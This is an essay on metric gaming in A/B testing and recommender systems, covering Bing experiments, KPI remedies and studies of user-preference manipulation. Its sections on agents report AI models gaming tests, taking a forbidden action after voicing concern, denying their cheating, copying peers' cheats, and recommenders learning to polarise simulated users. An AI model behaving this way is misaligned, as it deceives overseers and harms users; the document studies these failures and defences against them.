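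Evidence from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests that a team should not distrust every spectacular result. An early draft of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2018) analysed 1,466 Bing experiments, averaging about 19 million users each, after removing those with signs of technical faults. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Measured effects on it had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%, about 24 times as big. If effects followed a bell curve, one that large would essentially never occur. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article about the research, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's gains.

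If true effects have fat tails and measurement noise doesn't, the most extreme results mostly reflect real effects. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends discounting small measured gains heavily and outliers very little. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) adds that a company in this position should test many ideas on small samples, because even a small test can detect a huge success.

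In both lines of research, a very high score mostly reflects whichever part of it has the heavier tail, but the two differ about what counts as error. Bing's tests can establish that a change raised the measured success rate, but not that it helped people over the following year, and a change that games the success rate would also look like a large improvement. Bing's engineers considered long-run metrics more important, but mostly used short-run ones to decide what to launch because the long-run ones hardly moved. For one long-run metric, measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.158%, the same as the average standard error, so nearly all the variation was noise, and nobody can tell from such data which tail is heavier.

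A bounded score prevents the catastrophe in Kwa and colleagues' model, and a company could similarly cap the credit a team gets for any one launch. But if most of the gains come from a few outliers, a cap discourages the ideas that produce them. It seems better to repeat tests with extraordinary results, which exposes flukes and many bugs, and then follow the users for longer.

### Four remedies for managers

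MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* offers managers four remedies from machine learning, drawing on a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein.

Sohl-Dickstein starts from overfitting. A model learns from training data, which is a proxy for the situations it will meet later. At first it improves on both. Then it begins to learn quirks of the training data, and its performance on new cases stops improving and often gets worse. He argues that the same thing happens almost everywhere, and that once people optimise a proxy efficiently enough, they do worse on the goal than before.

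Overfitting is very well documented, but the general law that optimising a proxy harder eventually harms the goal is too strong. When the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, more optimisation keeps helping. The decline therefore requires another condition, such as a trade-off between the proxy and the goal. This makes it worth checking whether the business version of each remedy works for the same reason as the original.

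| Remedy | In machine learning | Business examples in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Stop training when results on separate data get worse | Regular metric reviews, minimum targets |
| Noise injection | Randomly alter the data or switch off parts of the model | Surprise audits, rotating staff |
| Capacity alignment | Match the model's complexity to the data | Simple metrics for start-ups, complex ones for large firms |
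| Regularisation | Penalise complexity | Limits and extra metrics that balance the main one |

Early stopping works because engineers also test the model on data it never trained on. They couldn't tell when to stop from the training score alone. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, likewise, the proxy score kept rising while the true score fell. MIT Sloan Management Review's best example includes such an independent measure. Intel pursued faster clock speeds until it found that its chips were overheating and that real computing performance was barely improving. By contrast, Amazon's switch from profit margins to free cash flow per share in 2004 may have been wise, but it wasn't early stopping, because it replaced one target with another.

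A product team could survey a random sample of users and pause work on a metric when satisfaction falls while the metric rises. The team would have to keep the survey out of ordinary launch decisions. Choosing launches by their survey results would be like training a model on its validation data, and the survey would become another target to optimise.

Minimum targets, such as answering 85% of enquiries within a day, limit how hard a team optimises, since nobody gains by exceeding them. But someone still has to know where to set them.

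Updating the proxy may be more useful than stopping. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ stages, with a reward model trained on new human feedback for each stage, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same. A company that refits its proxy on recent experiments does something similar, if the new data include measurements of the goal.

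**Noise injection** has less in common with its business version. When engineers rotate training photos or add random interference, a model can't rely on incidental details. Rotating the managers who judge a sales team works similarly, because the team can't tailor its pitch to one person's taste. But surprise audits mostly work by deterrence: people behave better because they might be caught and punished. The article reports that a dollar spent on random tax audits in the US can bring in up to six dollars of extra revenue, which is good evidence that audits work but doesn't show that adding noise does.

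The advice can backfire when applied to the metric itself. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, models a company in which teams get credit for the measured effects of what they launch. Random error benefits these teams because they can run many small, imprecise tests and launch the changes that happen to score well. In the model, as testing becomes nearly free, teams put almost all their effort into running more tests and almost none into ambitious ideas. This is probably a serious concern for companies that use AI agents to make experiments cheaper.

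Capacity alignment has the weakest connection to machine learning. The article advises companies to use complicated metrics only if they have the data and staff to check them, and cites WeWork's "community adjusted EBITDA", a profit measure that left out basic operating expenses. This is sensible advice about oversight, but in machine learning capacity belongs to the model that does the optimising, so the counterpart would be how much freedom a team has to change the product. Matching a model's capacity to its data isn't always safe either. Sohl-Dickstein points out that overfitting tends to be worst when a model has just enough parameters to fit its data exactly, and milder when it has far fewer or far more.

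Regularisation in machine learning is valuable because it penalises unusual solutions in general, so it works without anyone having identified the problem. It has a real business counterpart, but most of the article's examples are something else. Amazon's detection of fake seller reviews is policing, Netflix's division of hours viewed by running time is a better proxy, and Unilever's sustainability requirements are guardrails. Each addresses a problem the company had already identified. The article's suggestion of automatic reviews for teams that consistently beat their targets comes closest to regularisation.

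Kessler's remedy for noisy tests is a closer parallel, since it uses the same mathematics as machine learning. The company scores each launch by its estimated true effect, after correcting for the winner's curse, so a lucky result from a tiny test earns little credit. For bell curves, this correction is equivalent to a standard machine-learning penalty on large values.

One part of Amazon's store moved to this kind of scoring in 2024. Kessler compared five months before the change with the same five months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15%, and the ratio of real variation to noise more than doubled. Launches fell by over 50%, yet the estimated value of the testing programme rose by about 60%. There were no such changes in another part of the company, which kept the old scoring. However, Amazon tightened the link between the new scores and its launch rules at the same time,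 so the scoring may not explain all of the difference.

Even this remedy corrects only for noise in the measurement, so a team can't use it to detect that its metric no longer tracks its goal. The penalty that AI developers use to keep a language model close to its starting point has a similar limit. When Gao and colleagues added this penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score for the same divergence from its starting point but no higher gold score, and the effect was much like stopping training sooner.

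## Gaming a metric

A team can also meet its target in a way that doesn't serve the target's purpose. AI researchers call this specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gave the example of a student who gets the mark by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

### What counts as gaming

Nearly every metric leaves room for gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a metric hackable if raising it can lower the true goal. In symbols, there are two possible courses of action, $a$ and $b$, with

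$$M(b) > M(a) \quad\text{and}\quad G(b) < G(a)$$

where $M$ is the metric and $G$ the goal. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

A hackable metric makes gaming possible, but gaming occurs only if some process picks $b$ because it scores higher. That process can be a person, a training algorithm or a launch rule, and gaming doesn't require bad intentions.

Gaming differs from noise in a metric, where the score is high by luck. A lucky gain tends to vanish when the team repeats the test, while a gamed one comes back. In an honest mistake, a bug or a false belief produces the score, and nobody chose the behaviour to raise it. Fraud requires someone to knowingly falsify a record or deceive another person. A publisher who writes a teasing headline to win clicks has gamed the feed, but one who pays a click farm has committed fraud, because no reader made those clicks. The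 categories overlap, and a student who copies homework is arguably both gaming the grade and committing fraud.

### The search engine that improved by getting worse

A bug at Bing is a hard case for this definition. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which the bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's main long-term goals at the time included increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a success by the obvious measures.

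Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the search results. Kohavi and colleagues likened this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

The bug showed that both metrics were hackable, since a worse product scored higher. But it was a mistake rather than gaming, because nobody had chosen the bad results for their score. It would have become gaming if an automatic launch rule had kept the change because of its numbers, even if no one at Microsoft wanted worse search. The short definition should therefore also require that the behaviour arises or persists because it scores well.

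To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't measure success. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine answers quickly, but they also fall when people give up. The team therefore wanted fewer queries only if users had completed their task. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back, and this measure became a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments.

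Suppose a change cuts sessions per user by 1% and raises queries per session by 11%. Total queries rise by about 10%, which hides the loss of sessions, but the new criterion reveals it. Revenue still counts, but *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter on online experiments, explains that Bing later weighed it against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, because a company judged by revenue alone could cover its site with ads.

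The new metric, sessions per user, has weaknesses too. Bing experiments hardly move it. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi put their typical effect on it at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. It can also still be gamed in principle. If poor results made people give up and try again an hour later, Bing would record an extra session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but they had no good way to identify them.

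### Agents that cheat

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016), describes the classic AI case of gaming a metric. They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the program's score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

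*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward, like the one in the boat race, from a flawed environment, in which the scoring is reasonable but the agent finds a bug that lets it skip the challenge. Designers must change what they reward to fix the first problem, while the second usually needs a repair or an explicit rule. The two problems overlap because the reward and the environment together define the task.

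Today's AI agents sometimes cheat, at rates that vary widely by model. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of all.

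The ranking of close competitors means little because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom scores is far too big to be due to chance. Gray Swan also defines cheating somewhat more broadly than specification gaming. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent did free the space, so the deletion is arguably a harmful side effect rather than specification gaming.

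The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out anyway. Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used may miss cases.

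How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites earlier tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models gamed 0.7% of runs on general tasks but over 30% on research engineering. A company therefore can't use a public league table to predict how its own agents will behave.

### Who games a product metric

The ranking model is the case most similar to the boat, and Kuaishou's clickbait problem fits the definition exactly. But a ranking model can only reorder the items it is given. It can't write a misleading headline or alter the software that counts clicks, so it exploits flaws in the reward much more easily than flaws in the environment.

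Some of the easiest ways for a product team to game a metric are statistical. If a change has no effect and the team tests it once at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of seeing a significant difference. If the team checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%. Selective reporting has a similar effect. If the team tracks 20 independent metrics, a useless change has about a 40% chance of showing a significant improvement on at least one of them.

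Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, looked for early stopping in 2,101 commercial experiments on a platform that displayed results every day. They estimated that well over half of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among tests stopped this way, the share of "discoveries" with no real effect rose from about 33% to about 40%, a noticeable increase but a modest one compared with the third that would have been false anyway.

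Much early stopping of tests is probably honest error. Kohavi and colleagues describe feature owners who followed a test from its first day, saw the average effect climb for four days and concluded that users were warming to the feature. Such trends are often just noise, because early averages rest on little data and swing widely. Stopping early is gaming if the person knows this and wants the launch to count towards a bonus.

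Staff may resort to fraud when missing a target threatens their jobs, as happened at Wells Fargo. The US bank set its branch employees aggressive sales goals for accounts and other products. In 2016, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle with the US authorities. Employees called these practices "gaming", but opening an account in a customer's name without consent is fraud. The same sales goals also encouraged specification gaming, such as talking customers into accounts they would never use.

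People outside the company respond to its metrics as well, which is the adversarial case of Goodhart's law. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), The Wall Street Journal described an internal Facebook report on the turn towards "meaningful social interactions". The new ranking counted replies as meaningful, and angry posts drew replies. A political party in Poland estimated that the ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. The estimate is the party's own, but it is unflattering to the party.

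Sellers also game metrics, sometimes by fraud. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' ratings and sales rank improved, but the benefit faded within about a month. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star ratings rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

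### Judging ideas and searching for exploits

An A/B test can only evaluate a change that somebody has proposed. The boat program found the lagoon by trial and error, and nothing in its training marked driving in circles as absurd. At Bing, a version with terrible search results scored very well, but no engineer would have proposed it, and people investigated when it appeared by accident. In ordinary product work, most exploits of this kind go undiscovered because nobody is looking for them.

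This is the main reason to expect less gaming from an experiment programme than from a trained agent. The protection is only partial, because people notice which proposals win. If slightly pushier notifications keep passing tests, designers will suggest more of them, and over several years the company will have searched in that direction without anyone deciding to. That search is still slow, though, and people may be too embarrassed to propose some changes.

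AI agents that generate and test changes remove part of that protection. The best-documented case is Kuaishou's *AgentX*. Its agents both choose settings and write code, so they could in principle exploit the environment as well as the reward.

In another experiment in the paper by Kohavi and colleagues, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, and recorded clicks went up even though users hadn't changed their behaviour. Browsers report each click with a small signal, and some signals are lost when the next page opens too soon. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. An engineer who understands this will discard the result, but an agent that tries many small code changes and keeps whatever raises recorded clicks could end up adding the same delay.

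Even rare cheating matters when ideas are selected by a metric. Suppose 3 of 374 ideas are cheats, roughly the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, and that every cheat raises the metric while honest ideas succeed at about Kuaishou's rate of 10 in 374. Selecting on the metric alone would then pick about 10 honest ideas and 3 cheats, so nearly a quarter of the winners would be cheats. At the highest rate in those tests, 235 ideas would be cheats, far outnumbering the honest winners. These figures are only illustrative, because Kuaishou's agents do different work from Gray Swan's scenarios, and human reviewers and guardrails check their ideas before launch.

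An agent can game a company's metric without having been trained on it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking learned in training from gaming in deployment, when a finished model exploits flaws in the task it is given. A ranking model trained on clicks is an example of the first. A general-purpose agent that a company uses to raise clicks may do both, learning to cheat in training and then applying that habit to the new metric.

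*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. Cheating could spread in the same way at a company that lets its agents build on a shared log of past experiments.

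### Which defences work against people, and which against algorithms

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) sets out ways to make a metric harder to game, mostly with employees, schools and public bodies in mind. Some of these methods need changes before they can be applied to algorithms, because they depend on what the person being measured knows or fears.

**Secrecy** works against people who know the goal but not the exact measure, because their best guess is to aim at the goal. It becomes less effective as they see what the company rewards. Outsiders learn even faster when a feed shows thousands of publishers every day what it promotes. A company can't keep a reward signal secret from the model it trains on that signal, because training adjusts the model to the signal even if nobody explains it. A separate measure does work if it never enters training or launch decisions, such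 as a satisfaction survey that a team keeps out of its tests.

**Randomisation** is weaker against algorithms than it looks. Suppose a company scores a model on several metrics $m_k$ with random weights $w_k$ that it draws independently of the model's behaviour. Training raises the average score, which is

$$E\Big[\sum_k w_k m_k\Big] = \sum_k E[w_k]\,m_k$$

After many random draws of the weights, the model behaves as if they were fixed at their averages. But an employee whose bonus depends on one draw a year may decide that gaming the metric isn't worth the risk. Employees may also find the scheme unfair or stop trying. Manheim also suggests giving different metrics to randomly chosen groups, which is more clearly useful to a product company because it can then A/B test the incentives themselves.

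Random checks with a penalty are more promising. If cheating brings a gain $g$ and is caught with probability $p$, a penalty $F$ makes it a net loss on average once $pF > g$. Checking one case in twenty therefore requires a penalty of more than twenty times the gain. For an employee, being fired is often that large a penalty. An algorithm's designer can set any penalty, but it has an effect only if the checks take place during training and detect the cheating. Otherwise training favours the cheats that the checks miss.

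**Using several metrics** helps prevent gaming by both people and algorithms, because it changes the objective itself and doesn't rely on fear or ignorance. Manheim warns that the metrics must not share a weakness. Testing pupils in more subjects, for instance, doesn't stop them cheating in exams. Bing had this problem because queries and revenue both rose when its search results got worse. Adding sessions per user as a metric helped because worse results should lower it.

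**Audits after the fact** include Manheim's idea of deciding part of the metric only after everyone has acted, for example by discarding measures that people turn out to have gamed. Employees who expect this have a reason not to game the metric. Manheim advises explaining the procedure in advance and giving the decision to someone not directly involved, because managers could otherwise use it to justify favouritism. Audits also delay feedback. At Wells Fargo, checking how many new accounts customers ever used would probably have exposed the problem early, if someone senior had wanted to know.

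An audit can't deter a ranking model, because the model does not anticipate it. The audit helps only if engineers then retrain the model or remove the change. With AI agents, even a correct verdict may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The sensible response is to delete rejected cheats from the record that other agents read, and to close the loophole. *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark in which securing the test environment cut exploits by 87.7%. Kuaishou's whitelist of permitted settings is a similar defence, because it keeps agents from cheating by slowing down the click-logging code.

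Designers can also plant a loophole deliberately and check whether an agent exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable exploits into coding tasks, so that software can reliably tell when an agent uses one, without human or AI judges. A company could do the same in a copy of its experiment system before giving agents access to real users. Setting such traps for employees would damage trust, which is one of the harms Manheim wants designers to weigh, and could ruin careers, a risk that doesn't apply to AI agents.

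Manheim's idea of limiting maximisation is less dependable. He suggests that a bonus for reaching a sales target is less likely to produce aggressive selling than a reward that keeps growing with sales. But Wells Fargo employees had sales targets and opened millions of suspect accounts, apparently because many of them couldn't meet the targets honestly. A target relieves pressure only on people who can meet it. Similarly, an algorithm with a capped reward has no reason to go past the cap, but the cap won't stop it from cheating if that is the easiest way to get there.

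AI agents may be best suited to follow his advice to imagine how people could game a metric before adopting it. A company could give an agent simulated users and a copy of its measurement code, and ask it to raise the metric by any means. The company could then block each trick the agent finds before a product team, a seller or another agent finds it.

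## Systems that change what users want

A system can also raise its metric by changing the people who use it. A feed gets clicks by matching people's interests, so it could get more by finding better matches or by giving people interests that are easier to match. Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms already change their users this way. He wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

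Zach Freitas-Groff, posting on the EA Forum as zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that existing systems did. Russell's claim combines four premises:

1. Changing people in this way would raise the metric.
2. The algorithm can detect that it would.
3. The algorithm can bring the change about.
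4. Algorithms in use have done so.

Making users more predictable only sometimes raises the metric. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. But suppose someone is equally likely to want football or cooking each evening, and clicks on 80% of the items that match and none of the others. A feed that can't tell which they want gets a click 40% of the time. If they come to want football every evening, it gets one 80% of the time. In this case there is an incentive to make the user more predictable, although a feed that shows both items on the same screen has much less to gain.

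Freitas-Groff expected any gain from making people predictable to be hard to detect, because noise and the larger gain from showing people what they would already click on would swamp it. Noise is the weaker objection for a big platform. A standard test needs about 144 million recommendations in each group to detect a rise in the click rate from 10% to 10.01%. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform that shows about 400 videos a day to each of over 400 million users, or 160 billion in total. The true requirement is higher because clicks by the same person are related, but the platform still has more than enough data. It is harder to work out which of thousands of earlier recommendations made someone click today.

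The objection about easier gains is stronger. Training tends to find large, immediate improvements first, and many of these come from matching people's present tastes. The objection weakens as a product matures and the easy improvements run out.

Whether a feed can change people at all is also uncertain. Freitas-Groff pointed out that partisan news channels seem to change their viewers only through long exposure. So a feed would have to recommend the same kind of video many times, and the clicks on those videos would probably matter more to its score than any later change in the viewer. Ozzie Gooen replied that long exposure is plausible, because people spend a lot of time on YouTube and it keeps recommending the same clusters of videos. They also disagreed about whether such media change what people want or only what they believe. Gooen thought the two were hard to separate, and asked which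 of them a view about abortion would be.

Even if people who use a feed do become more extreme, there is a simpler explanation than Russell's. A commenter called reallyeli argued that extreme content gets clicks straight away, so an algorithm that maximises clicks would show it even if it changed nobody, and any radicalisation would be a by-product. To separate the two explanations, reallyeli suggested letting an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people would click on but that would polarise those who did. Only Russell's explanation predicts that the algorithm would ever choose the polarising item.

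If the change in what users want is a by-product of popular content, a product team can respond by ranking that content lower. But this may not work if training favours whatever makes users predictable, because the system may find another way to make them predictable.

### Incentives that a system can't see

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) made the question of detection more precise. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news feed could cause one by changing its readers' interests or by driving some readers away. Such shifts can be good. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake changes the data it receives by preventing the crashes it predicts.

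Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to run together when they say that a system has an incentive:

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is **revealed** if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is **pursued** if the system actually behaves that way.

If a news feed is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some readers are harder to predict than others, it has an incentive to drive the less predictable readers away. The incentive stays hidden from a model that learns from one click at a time, because its training doesn't connect articles with who comes back next month. A different training method might reveal the incentive, but the feed might still not act on it, perhaps because learning which articles drive those readers away is too hard.

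An argument that predictable users are worth more shows only that an incentive to make users predictable exists. Whether a system's behaviour reveals that incentive depends on how the company trains and selects its models.

### A test with two numbers

When a complicated system doesn't act on an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden from the system or the system detected it and failed to act. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive it could detect.

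In one of these unit tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an expected penalty of 2 per round. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second adds about 0.25 to its penalty on the first but removes the penalty of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25. It lowers its penalty by making the task easier, much as a feed might make its users easier to predict.

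Ordinary training passed the test because it corrects each prediction using only the error from that round, so it never rewards a bad guess for its benefit in the next round.

The experimenters then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to guess above 0.5 now scored well at the end of an interval, so the outer loop copied it. Although the scoring rule hadn't changed, learners often failed the test under this method, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

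A second test gave similar results. In each round the learner could cooperate, which lost it half a point immediately but gained it one point in the next round. The experimenters set it to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, but with population-based training it often did. Q-learning, a common method, settled on cooperating in 10 of 30 runs from a favourable starting point, even without an outer loop. This happened because a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so the point it earned last round looks like an immediate reward for cooperating. Training a system to count only immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if the future didn't matter.

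Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another learner gets the benefit of the easier task. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training.

Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training with 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The experimenters had built in some change, so the finding is only that population-based training increased it. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and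 context swapping made little difference to it. The researchers thought context swapping unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, and a recommender that suits one group of readers may not suit the next.

### Can A/B tests act as the outer loop?

A company that chooses between ranking models by A/B test also has a process that selects among learners, although Krueger and colleagues do not discuss this case. In a long test, each group of users keeps the same model for weeks. If one model makes its users easier to please, its metric rises and the company launches it. A long test can therefore reward a model for changing its users, even if nothing in the model's own training did.

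The resulting pressure is probably weak. Population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop because it copies whole trained models many times during a single training run, while most methods only adjust settings. A company that launches the better of two trained models also selects whole models, but it has two candidates instead of the 10 to 1,000 in the unit tests, it may choose only a few times a year, and noise often decides the result. If both models change their users to the same degree, the test can't favour either for doing so. Automated experimenters like Kuaishou's agents would strengthen the pressure by adding candidates and rounds of selection.

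Companies also do something roughly equivalent to context swapping, since they usually assign users to new random groups for each test. Users who were lastingly changed by one model are then spread across the models in the next test. This cancels effects that take longer than a test to appear, but not effects that appear during it.

That creates a dilemma about how long to run tests. Longer tests catch more delayed harm, but they also give influence over users more time to pay off. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He hates them at first, so showing him one scores −100. It also converts him, and each one after that scores 100. If doing nothing scores zero, converting him over $H$ steps earns

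$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

A system that plans three or more steps ahead converts Bob, while one that plans only one step ahead does not. Clickbait shows the opposite pattern. Its downsides come later, so a system with a short horizon uses it and one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

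### Recommenders with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning method would find "user tampering" by itself, meaning that the recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would sometimes make a different recommendation had it trained in a world where recommendations didn't affect what people later prefer. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the system intends.

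Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender, trained by Q-learning, that offers a user 30 political articles, one after another, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a fixed chance of clicking on each source, but when left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people on social media.

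They trained the recommender on five simulated users and evaluated it over 10,000 runs with each. For everyone except the centrist, it learned much the same strategy:

- In the first quarter of the run, it worked out which side the user was on.
- In the second quarter, it mostly recommended the opposing side, which few of these users clicked on.
- In the second half, it recommended the user's own side, which they now clicked on more often.

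This can increase the total number of clicks. A strongly left-wing user in the simulation starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. At those rates, thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. If showing ten right-wing articles first were enough to raise the user's rate for left-wing ones to 75%, those ten would bring one click and twenty left-wing articles after them would bring 15, for a total of 16.

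The harmful phase consists of showing people the other side's views, so it wouldn't look like a filter bubble, and a guardrail that required political diversity might have allowed it.

A crude alternative did about as well by recommending the first ten articles at random and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on the manipulative strategy when it had so little advantage. The result could also reassure a company, because avoiding that strategy would have made almost no difference to performance.

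The simulation supports the premise that an algorithm can detect the benefit of changing its users, but it can't show that real feeds are able to change people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to polarise. Real opinions also presumably take more than 30 articles to change and are subject to many other influences.

### Penalising a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a three-step method for companies to check a recommender for preference shifts before launching it. These shifts are changes in what users want that the recommender itself causes.

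1. Train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would develop under a new recommender.
2. Compare that development with changes that seem safe. The paper uses two benchmarks: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences they would develop if the feed were random, which it calls "natural" shifts.
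3. Add the comparison to the recommender's objective, so that training penalises departures from the benchmarks.

In the experiment, the recommender's score for an item $x_t$ is the sum of three terms with equal weight:

$$x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the user's current preferences, $u_0$ for their starting preferences, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ for the preferences they would have had with a random feed. Each product measures how well the item suits one of these sets of preferences. A recommender can still earn points by appealing to a taste it has created, but it loses points if the same item would have displeased the user at the start.

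All the users were simulated, and their preferences started close together. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random for certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. For the historical data, they generated 10,000 interactions of ten steps each. The table shows average total scores over 1,000 runs for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

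| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but it did so by recommending items that users would, on average, have found worthless at the start. The penalty largely corrected this. The penalised version has the highest sum, but this isn't independent evidence in its favour, because it was trained to increase that sum.

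The penalty also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that celebrates launches for gains of a fraction of a percent would consider it enormous. The size of the loss depends on how much manipulation raises engagement, and they chose a setting in which it raises engagement a lot.

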